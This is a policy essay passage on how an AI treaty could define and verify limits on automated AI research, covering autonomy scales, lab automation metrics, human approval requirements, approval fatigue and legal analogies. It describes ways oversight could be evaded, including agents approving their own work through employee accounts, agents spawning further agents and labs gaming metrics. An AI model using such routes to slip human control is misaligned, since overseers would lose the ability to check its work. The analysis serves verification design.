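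Companies also already have unpublished methods. Once the treaty took effect, inspectors could not tell whether such a method was a trade secret from 2025 or a violation from the previous week. Companies could deposit sealed descriptions of their existing methods before then, although some would surely deposit half-finished ideas so they could later claim them as existing methods.

Even a truly new method proves only that somebody did research, and that may not have been the laboratory using it. The method might have come from a country outside the treaty or from a pure mathematics journal. A sensible treaty would therefore block a training run at once if it used an unlisted method, but would require an investigation before anyone accused the laboratory of inventing the method.

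### Work with two uses

Faster training code is the most common hard case. Suppose an agent rewrites a company's training code so that the company's chips spend 50% of their time calculating instead of 40%. A training run then takes four fifths of the time but uses the same number of FLOP. The earliest draft restricts this work because it makes AI development more efficient. Under the agreement, its legality depends on whether "computational resources" means operations or chip time, and on whether a 20% saving is dramatic. A 20% saving probably isn't dramatic, so the work would be legal. Claude's two-hour repair of Anthropic's crashing training jobs is an easier case, because the repair got an existing system working again and produced no new method.

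Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is harder to classify. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good outputs, and a better way to reward honest answers may also be a better way to reward correct computer code. Anthropic's agents worked on a problem with a similar overlap when they studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A good method would help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but it would also help a company improve its ordinary products by training a strong model on tasks for which correct answers are scarce. The agents' score measured how well the strong model performed, so the same score would be both a safety result and an advance in ability. More evidence would not help an inspector classify this work, because it belongs to both categories.

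The article's wording leaves it unclear whether some chip research is restricted. Suppose a phone maker designs a chip that recognizes speech using half as much battery power. The list of restricted subjects includes more efficient AI chips, with no minimum size or speed. MIRI's definition of AI chips includes neural processing units, which are common in phones, and even hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. Yet the article opens by restricting only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and a phone chip would hardly do either.

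The phone maker's lawyers would argue that this opening limits every item on the list. A rival government could answer that being on the list is enough. The 1985 dispute over the ABM Treaty grew out of the same kind of ambiguity. The drafters could prevent another dispute by adding one sentence that states which part prevails, or by exempting chips below a stated speed.

### Exceptions for narrow applications and for safety

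The agreement permits and encourages research on specific uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities. The treaty's technical body could also authorize special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

A company could abuse the exceptions by training a "medical research assistant" that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code to analyze the results, all of which an AI researcher also does. MIRI's examples of permitted applications even include "scientific discovery", and AI research is a science.

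Inspectors could ignore the label and test the finished model on other tasks. If a diagnostic model can also design a training run, it isn't narrow. Finding no such ability is only weak evidence that a model is narrow, because, as Scher notes, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Drafters could also set a condition on the training data. To keep models from automating AI research, Scher suggests that computer code might make up no more than 5% of that data. Such a cap would be easier to check than a statement of purpose, though it would also rule out some legitimate medical software.

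The case for a safety exception is that a pause achieves little if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. The exception might also make the pause last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing frontier AI. In one worked example, they can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if both do matching safety research and can verify it. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but verification plausibly matters in any case, because a country that suspects its rival's safety program is a disguised weapons program will want to leave. Gan also finds that cheaper monitoring prolongs cooperation, so a safety exception that is expensive to police could undo some of its own benefit.

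*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several ways to slow a leading laboratory down. In one, the laboratory stops dedicated research on new abilities and moves the freed computing to safety research. A regulator would then have to check that "safety compute does safety research". If all the computing served customers instead, the regulator would not need this check, but the laboratory would do no safety research.

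The simplest way to abuse a safe harbour for safety research would be to rename a team. A laboratory could also train a more capable model and say that its safety researchers needed a dangerous model to study. The safe harbour would be harder to abuse if it depended on what the laboratory does rather than the reasons it gives. Testing a finished model, examining its parameters or building a system to monitor it leaves the parameters unchanged, and inspectors could verify this. The treaty could treat safety work that trains models as controlled research and require laboratories to register it in advance.

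The treaty could also require laboratories to publish their safety results, so that outsiders could see whether a laboratory that claimed 10,000 chips for safety had produced anything. But publication would give any dual-use method to everyone, including secret projects. Laboratories could instead deposit sensitive results with the verification body, though this would remove most of the outside scrutiny.

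### The American rules on gain-of-function research

The closest real attempt to define dangerous research in words comes from biology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and people fear that scientists will make a germ more contagious or deadly and then accidentally let it escape.

In October 2014 the United States government paused funding for projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. The definition was short and named specific viruses, but it also covered work to adapt the MERS virus to mice, which researchers wanted in order to test treatments. Officials soon exempted some of the paused projects.

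In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system of review. The new definition was based on danger to people. It covered germs that somebody had made more contagious or more virulent, if they were likely to spread uncontrollably among humans and cause serious disease. It explicitly excluded the surveillance of natural germs and the production of vaccines. A policy written in 2024 would have widened oversight again. In May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to halt or review "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write new rules.

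The government paused 40 projects as a result, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that people feared. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The new rules came out on July 28, 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) reports that the director of the National Institutes of Health called them the first "explicit prohibition" of such research. They appear to cover all pathogens rather than a specific list. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of work, including reviving extinct germs and experiments that could make a germ more contagious or better at evading the immune system. Researchers must identify dangerous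 work themselves and weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. An independent committee then reviews the work. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for five years. The 40 projects remain paused.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to scare people away from all infectious disease research. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could "complicate, not clarify" the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Martonicz (2026) reported in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that other specialists worry about preparations for the next outbreak.

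MIRI's drafts instead went from a broad list to a narrower one, but both sets of drafters wrote rules that depend on predicting results. A biologist has to judge whether an experiment might make a germ more contagious, and an AI researcher would have to judge whether a method might significantly increase a model's abilities. Often the only way to find out is to do the experiment. The 2017 exclusions avoided this problem by naming activities, which a reviewer can recognize from a research plan.

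The American government also had an easier task than treaty inspectors would have. It was deciding whom to fund, so scientists had to describe their plans in writing and wait for an answer. Officials could refuse without proving that anyone had broken a rule. AI companies pay for their own research, and their agents can start thousands of experiments in a night. The White House wants to control privately funded biology as well, but it needs a new law from Congress to do so.

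## Defining the ban by how independently AI agents work

A treaty could leave human researchers alone and forbid only AI agents from doing restricted research "autonomously". Such a ban would match the concern behind it more closely than a list of restricted subjects would. But an agent can be independent in one respect while a person directs it closely in another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that growing AI participation in research does not by itself show recursive self-improvement, and that anyone who claims AI is improving itself autonomously has to specify "the degree and location of human involvement".

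### Five parts of independence

Drafters could require a laboratory to record five facts about each project:

- how long the agents worked without human input
- who chose the question
- who designed the experiments
- who judged the results
- how many agents each person directed at once

The length of a task can mean either the time the agent takes or the time a person would take. When Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, it means tasks that take a person 12 hours. By that measure, Claude's two-hour repair of the crashing training jobs counts as two or three days. Inspectors can read the agent's time from logs, but as models get faster, they will do more research in the same eight hours. Using human time avoids this problem, but somebody has to estimate it for every task.

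The human's choice of research question can also become a formality. If a researcher asks an agent for ten ideas and takes the top one, the log records a human choice, even if the agent came up with and ranked the ideas. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so models may not choose better in general, but researchers have a growing reason to ask them.

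Agents often have more independence in some of the five parts than in others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that nine agents worked in parallel, for about 89 hours each, in Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models. Humans set only the problem and the scoring rules. Ordinary coding sessions give agents less freedom. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 of them and found that people usually decide what to do while Claude decides how. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew the field well. A limit on work per instruction would therefore restrict experts most, although they are the people most likely to notice a mistake.

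*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides the cycle differently, into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and incorporating it into the system. The five facts above leave out incorporation, which might deserve its own line because a change doesn't improve the system until someone installs it.

### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to combine such facts into a single scale. On September 10, 2026, researchers in China posted a paper that ranks AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by their ability to improve themselves, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* People lead most of the development at the lower levels. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, describes the levels as a range from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process.

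This scale seems to mix how little people do with what the system improves. An agent that rewrites its own research procedure while a person checks every line would rank high on what it improves but low on independence. Developers also rank their own systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. A high ranking carries no penalty today, but if a treaty banned Level 4, companies would have an incentive to rank their agents at Level 3. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence for its improvement.

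*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a scale that might help inspectors more. It sorts systems into five levels, L0 to L4, by what they change, from their outputs up to the criteria for judging those outputs. Each level has matching external audits and controls, so an inspector who knew a system's level would know what to check.

In an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks which "configurations" of AI development call for stronger safeguards. A treaty could take that approach by listing forbidden combinations of the five facts, such as agents that both design the experiments and judge the results, without ranking anything. The campaign group ControlAI has a much simpler condition, "no AIs improving AIs". This avoids arguments about levels, but read literally it would forbid an AI tool from fixing a typo in training code.

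### Where Anthropic's 26% comes from

The scale that companies use comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that people do at a leading AI company and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI had automated it. Anthropic applied the same levels to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

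| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | AI does nothing, helps occasionally, or assists while a person mostly drives | Under 10% |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close human direction | Between 64% and 74% |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | About 26% |
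| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

The share at Level 4 had been below 1% in February. In August, a ban at Level 5 would have stopped none of the work at Anthropic, a ban at Level 4 would have stopped a quarter of it, and a ban at Level 3 would have stopped nearly all of it.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

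The result depends heavily on the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, because most of the work is rated Level 3. If a more generous grader moved a quarter of that work up to Level 4, the share that Claude led would rise from 26% to at least 42%. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and a company's model is not a neutral grader of that company's work.

A company could also lower the figure without changing its research. Suppose it has 100 equally weighted tasks and agents lead 26 of them. If it splits each of the other 74 in two, agents lead 26 out of 174, or 15%. The task list also describes how humans work, and agents may not need to do some of those tasks, such as writing each other memos. Epoch AI warns that a list like this could completely miss progress that AI systems make by other routes. A reader of the Redwood Research blog similarly objected that the fraction of work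 done by AI ignores how AI changes what work a company does.

An outside inspector couldn't reproduce the 26% figure from what Anthropic has published. Inspectors would need the Slack messages and work records, which contain many secrets, and would have to grade a random sample themselves. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, which would make such a check possible. It also expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down. That is reasonable, but a treaty would give companies a reason to change the numbers even if the research stayed the same.

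The closest thing so far to an inspection of automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, but it needed much of the same evidence as treaty inspectors would. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

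METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Treaty inspectors could hardly accuse a government on that basis. They would also be too slow, because the share of work that Claude leads would rise by about ten percentage points during an 11-week inspection if it kept growing at its average rate between February and August.

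### Shares of code and completed tasks

Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes would be easier to reproduce, because software teams keep a history of every change and who submitted it, and an inspector could count the lines. The inspector would first have to decide which lines to count. The Decoder reported that the share was over 80% for the production codebase but over 90% with scripts and experimental code included. A company could still get under a limit on this share by having employees submit the agents' code under their own names.

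Even an honestly reported share of AI-written code is a poor measure of how independently agents work. If an engineer dictates every function to an agent, the code is 100% AI-written but the agent has almost no autonomy. AI also lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code", according to a post on the Redwood Research blog, so the share can rise much faster than the agents' contribution to research.

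OpenAI measures how many research tasks its agents complete without human intervention. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that the figure had been 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

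The 46% figure is a success rate, so it is an awkward test of independence. An agent that fails after working alone for four hours is as independent as one that succeeds, and may have tried something more dangerous. A treaty based on the success rate would therefore miss over half of the unsupervised attempts.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company rated success from January to July. An AI classifier judged each task, and the company left out those with uncertain outcomes. If agents attempt 1,000 tasks, 200 have uncertain outcomes, and agents complete 368 (46%) of the other 800, the true success rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

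Inspectors could reproduce this measure if they had the logs, drew their own sample, and had people check some of the classifier's labels. Anthropic did something similar in its study of coding sessions, comparing a model's classifications with automatically recorded usage data. But a company could easily lower the rate by having researchers send one needless message during a task, so that an unaided success counts as an assisted one. It could also change the mix of tasks, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

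OpenAI's September report also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That share probably understates the agents' influence on planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for the next project takes thousands of lines.

Companies published all of these figures voluntarily. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls such releases "patchy" in *When AI Builds AI* and recommends collecting evidence more systematically. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. They think no single metric is enough.

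The permission lists look most useful for a treaty. An inspector can log in with an agent's account, try to start a forbidden experiment and see whether the system blocks it, all without reading anyone's research. Chan and colleagues also suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Those would inform policy, but industry totals wouldn't help an inspector judge a single laboratory.

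### Automated methods that predate AI agents

Engineers let programs run experiments overnight long before AI agents existed. In hyperparameter search, a program trains a model many times with different settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and keeps the best result. Neural architecture search does the same with different network designs. Both can run for days without human supervision.

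A ban based only on how long a system runs without human input would forbid techniques that university students use. CSET notes that some people see automated AI research as an extension of existing software tools, and these old techniques are the best argument for that view.

Drafters could exclude simple search programs by limiting the ban to AI agents. But a company could then have an agent spend ten minutes writing a search program that tests 10,000 designs after the agent stops, and the logs would show only those ten minutes as agent work.

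A better distinction appears in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes it from a 2015 scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. "Weak" self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and inevitably brings diminishing returns, and architecture search is the standard example. "Strong" self-improvement makes the system better at improving. Nobody can inspect a system for diminishing returns, but inspectors can check whether somebody fixed the framework in advance. A safe harbour might read:

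> A search is exempt if, before it starts, a person has listed every setting the program may change and the permitted values of each, and no AI agent can add to the list.

The list would be an ordinary file that the laboratory could register before the search. Inspectors couldn't judge a search by the list's length, because even fifty settings with ten values each allow 10^50 combinations. An agent could also draft the list for a person to submit, so this safe harbour is better at limiting what happens during a search than at controlling who designed it.

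Anthropic's regular speed test illustrates the limit of the safe harbour. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. A person sets the goal and the scoring, as in hyperparameter search, but Claude may rewrite the code in any way that passes the checks. The safe harbour wouldn't apply because there is no list of permitted changes. Excluding this kind of work seems right, since a 52-fold speedup in real training code would be a major advance.

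The same wording would also cover AIDE², a system that *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes. In AIDE², one agent rewrites the software around another agent that does research, and it keeps the changes that do well on held-out tests. The underlying model never changes, so MIRI's definition of training methods would not cover this. A definition based on independence covers it easily, because agents propose every change and test results determine which ones are kept.

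### A thousand agents overnight

Suppose a researcher types a question at 8 p.m., starts a thousand agents and goes home. The agents work for 12 hours.

| | Architecture search | Engineer with one coding agent | Researcher with a thousand agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without human input | Days | Minutes | 12 hours |
| Who chooses the question | A person | A person | A person |
| Who designs the experiments | A program, from a person's list | A person and an agent | Agents |
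| Who judges the results | A program, by a fixed score | A person | Agents first, then a person |
| Agents per person | None | 1 | 1,000 |

By morning the agents have done 12,000 hours of work, about six years' worth for one person working 250 eight-hour days a year. A rule requiring a human to choose the research question would allow all of it. If the researcher spent the whole next day reading the results, they would have 29 seconds for each agent's work. In practice, an AI system would decide what the researcher sees. Anthropic already sorts its agents' activity this way for safety. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer.

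A limit of eight hours without human input wouldn't stop this either, because the researcher could send a message during the night. A limit of four agents per person would be harder to get around, but a company with 250 researchers could register four agents in each person's name and let one researcher direct all 1,000. The limit would also have to count agents that other agents start, as OpenAI does in its own figures. Otherwise the researcher could direct one agent that directs 999 more.

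Company averages would hide the problem. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. In an organization of 1,000 people, the overnight project would add 1.5 to that figure, the same as if each person had left one agent running for 12 hours. Spending per person would reveal more, and companies already track it. OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the figure for top researchers at $23,000.

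Drafters could deal with both time and numbers by adding up the agents' hours:

> Agents work independently if they design experiments and work more than 100 combined hours on a project between one human decision and the next.

One agent would reach this 100-hour limit in just over four days, and a thousand agents in six minutes. Anthropic's nine agents would have needed a human decision about every 11 hours, which is a small burden. Hyperparameter search would be exempt under the safe harbour. The 100-hour figure is only an illustration. Inspectors would have to treat projects that share code and a goal as one, because otherwise a company would declare a thousand separate projects to avoid the limit.

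The inspectors would also need to know what counts as a decision. If typing "continue" counts, the researcher with a thousand agents could comply by typing it every six minutes.

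## Defining the ban by required human approval

A treaty could list the steps in AI research that a person must approve and forbid any work that skips those approvals, instead of measuring how independent agents are. Drafters would still have to define approval, but inspectors would know where in the process to look for a human decision.

### What the Beijing statement would forbid

Chinese and Western scientists proposed a rule of this kind in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Under the rule in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI may be "able to copy or improve itself" only if it has "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according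 to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

The scientists offered this as a principle to build on, not as treaty text. If a treaty used it verbatim, it would be stricter than it looks in some ways and looser in others.

The words "able to" make the rule apply to what a system can do, not only what it has done. An agent with permission to start training runs on its own would break the rule even if it had never started one. Inspectors could check for this by testing the agent's permissions.

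The statement requires human assistance as well as approval. An employee who signs off on a training run that agents then prepare and launch alone has approved it but hasn't clearly assisted. The scientists didn't specify how much help is enough, so a company could argue that its staff assist by keeping the computers running.

Extending the ban to new systems closes a loophole, because a company could otherwise say that its model had built a different model rather than improved itself. But researchers test most ideas on small models, which are less capable than the agents running the tests, so agents could arguably run thousands of these experiments without approval. The company would need approval only when it used the results to train a large model. The statement also doesn't limit how much one approval can cover, so a chief executive could explicitly approve a year of automated research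 in one sentence.

### Where to require approval

Drafters could require approval at any of five steps, each of which leaves a different record.

| Step | Record | What the record doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | A dated document with a signature and any edits | Whether the signer considered other plans |
| Launch of an experiment | An entry in the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, with the account, time and code version | Whether anyone read the code |
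| Code merge, which adds a change to the company's shared code | A version history with the author, reviewer and comments | Whether the reviewer understood the change |
| Start of a large training run | A sign-off, a scheduler entry and a rise in the site's power use | Whether the signer was free to refuse |
| Use of a new model by research agents | A change in the agents' settings | Whether the signer read the test results |

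Inspectors can verify the signatures quite easily. A program could check that every job in the scheduler has an approval with an earlier time stamp. If 10,000 jobs ran and only 9,990 had approvals, the program would list the other ten without showing inspectors any of the research. Any two inspectors who ran it would get the same list. An agent might use an employee's account to approve its own work, but requiring a physical key with a fingerprint reader would make that difficult.

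A signature does not show that the signer understood the experiment. An employee who approves 500 experiments in an eight-hour day without breaks has 57.6 seconds for each. The records would be complete and every approval would be genuine, but nobody could have understood 500 experiments in that time.

The number of approvals depends heavily on which step requires them. A project might have one research plan, a few code merges a day and hundreds of experiments. If a person approves only the plan, they have time to think about it, but the agents are free to decide almost everything else. Requiring approval for every experiment covers everything the agents run, but the person will soon be approving experiments with little thought.

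### How carefully people review

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI agents, used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

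An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had let through.

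Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The gap is also so large that a better study would probably still find one.

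By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned approval requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. A treaty that requires "explicit" approval should therefore state that a standing permission doesn't count.

Besides fatigue, automation bias can also weaken review. People tend to accept a machine's advice even when their own judgment would have been better. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified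 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. When Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. They may be rejecting plans they find clumsy rather than dangerous, so this doesn't show that they would catch a harmful one. It does suggest that a treaty should focus its human approvals on plans and large training runs.

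On these figures, a treaty requiring human approval of every command could make laboratories less safe if it led the laboratories to drop automated checks. But those checks are also AI systems, often from the same developer as the agents, so a flaw in that developer's models could affect both. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

### What European law counts as a human decision

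European data protection law already addresses token approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company cannot escape the rule by having an employee click "accept". The authorities require meaningful oversight, not "a token gesture", from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

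The European Union's highest court went further on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

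The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumers' applications in almost all cases. The court also noted that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in the law, because the lender, which made the formal decision, couldn't explain the score.

Treaty drafters could borrow the reasoning in SCHUFA. Suppose agents rank research plans every week, and over four years a manager chooses the top plan in 204 weeks out of 208. Under the SCHUFA approach, the agents' ranking would count as the decision even though a person signed every plan. Inspectors could calculate the rate of agreement from records without reading the plans.

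Good advice produces the same pattern. If the agents' top plan really is the best one nearly every week, a careful manager will choose it as often as a careless one. A manager could also lower the rate of agreement by rejecting a tenth of the plans at random. A high rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation.

Data protection law also protects people who have a reason to complain. Someone who is refused a loan may go to court, and the court can demand documents. An AI experiment that nobody really reviewed has no obvious victim, so a treaty would have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to find it.

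### Human control of autonomous weapons

Diplomats have spent over a decade on a similar question about weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to work out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might contain. Autonomous weapon systems are usually described as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention (Palayer and Bruun, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

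The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but none of the measures it listed required a person to approve each attack. People would limit the types of targets, the duration and area of the weapon's operation, and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, and people would have to be able to deactivate it in time.

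This approach would suit AI research quite well. A person could approve a project with a fixed subject, an end date, a maximum number of experiments and a limit on computing, none of which the agents could change. Inspectors would check the logs against these limits and wouldn't have to judge how hard the person had thought about each experiment. However, a company could set the limits so high that they never restricted the research.

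In its August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments to keep such detail, including the practical measures on human control and the requirements that the weapons' operation be predictable and traceable.

The last negotiating session began on August 31. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks, the chair deleted a paragraph because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. He also preferred "material" to "substantially", which he considered ambiguous. MIRI's drafts also use "materially", which is hardly easier to apply than "substantially".

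The group's report, adopted by consensus on September 4, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by what the system can do "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, calls the definition a mixed success. The definition depends on capability, so it might cover a sensor merely because the sensor could feed data to an autonomous weapon. A ban on systems "capable of" automated AI research might likewise cover ordinary coding tools.

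In the United Nations transcript of that session, the chair drew a more useful distinction between a category of targets, within which the weapon selects, and a specific group that military personnel have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon still meets the definition if personnel choose only the category. A similar line would work for research. A manager who approves twenty listed experiments has chosen specific experiments rather than a category such as "tests of new optimizers". Inspectors could compare the list with the jobs that ran.

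The final report of the UN talks on killer robots affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that governments, including Russia and the United States, had weakened the text, which no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability would matter most to an inspector, because without records nobody can show whether a person exercised control.

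Governments also disagreed about the words they kept. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that control doesn't mean constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that it wanted states to decide for themselves what form control should take. If each state may choose its own form of control, an inspector has no standard to compare a state's conduct with.

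By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the parties decide by consensus. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Making approval harder to fake

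A minimum review time would be easy to check. If each approval had to take ten minutes, 500 approvals would occupy eleven people for a working day. The software could lock the "approve" button until the time was up, but reviewers could still approve work without reading it.

A daily cap on approvals per person would reduce fatigue. Anthropic's experiment supports a cap, since the share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but even fresh reviewers missed more than four fifths of them. A company could also get around the cap by bundling experiments. With a cap of 20 approvals a day and 20 experiments per approval, one person could approve 400 experiments in an eight-hour day, spending 72 seconds on each. The cap should therefore limit the number of experiments each person can approve.

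Treaties could require named approvers with suitable qualifications. Inspectors could then pick an experiment from the previous week and ask its approver what it tested and what would have been a reason to refuse it. Someone who signed without reading would struggle to answer, though an honest answer might reveal company secrets. Approvers would also need real authority. If managers routinely overrule refusals, inspectors should be able to see this in the records, but an employee who fears losing a promotion may never refuse.

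Written reasons would help less than they used to, because an agent can produce a convincing paragraph in seconds. They would be more useful if approvers had to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, for the reason the mammogram experiment suggests. Time stamps would show the order, but an approver could still ask a different AI system for an opinion first.

The best evidence would come from inspectors planting test cases among the real requests, such as a plan that clearly breaks the treaty, and seeing whether the approver refuses them. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be safe, since approving the altered request never ran anything dangerous.

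Testing human approvers fairly would require enough tests to limit the effect of chance. Suppose an approver must catch at least eight out of ten test violations. Someone who normally catches 90% of violations would fail about 7% of the time, while someone who catches only half would pass about 5% of the time. With 200 tests spread across a laboratory's approvers, chance would have little effect on the result, so it makes more sense to judge the laboratory than the individual.

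A laboratory could do well on these tests by having an AI system screen the requests and warn its staff. The screening would be useful, but a good score would no longer show that people had judged the requests, so inspectors would have to run some tests with the warnings off. Because planted cases need a right answer, they can show whether approvers notice a forbidden experiment, but not whether people are choosing the direction of the research.

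Drafters could combine several of these repairs in a safe harbour:

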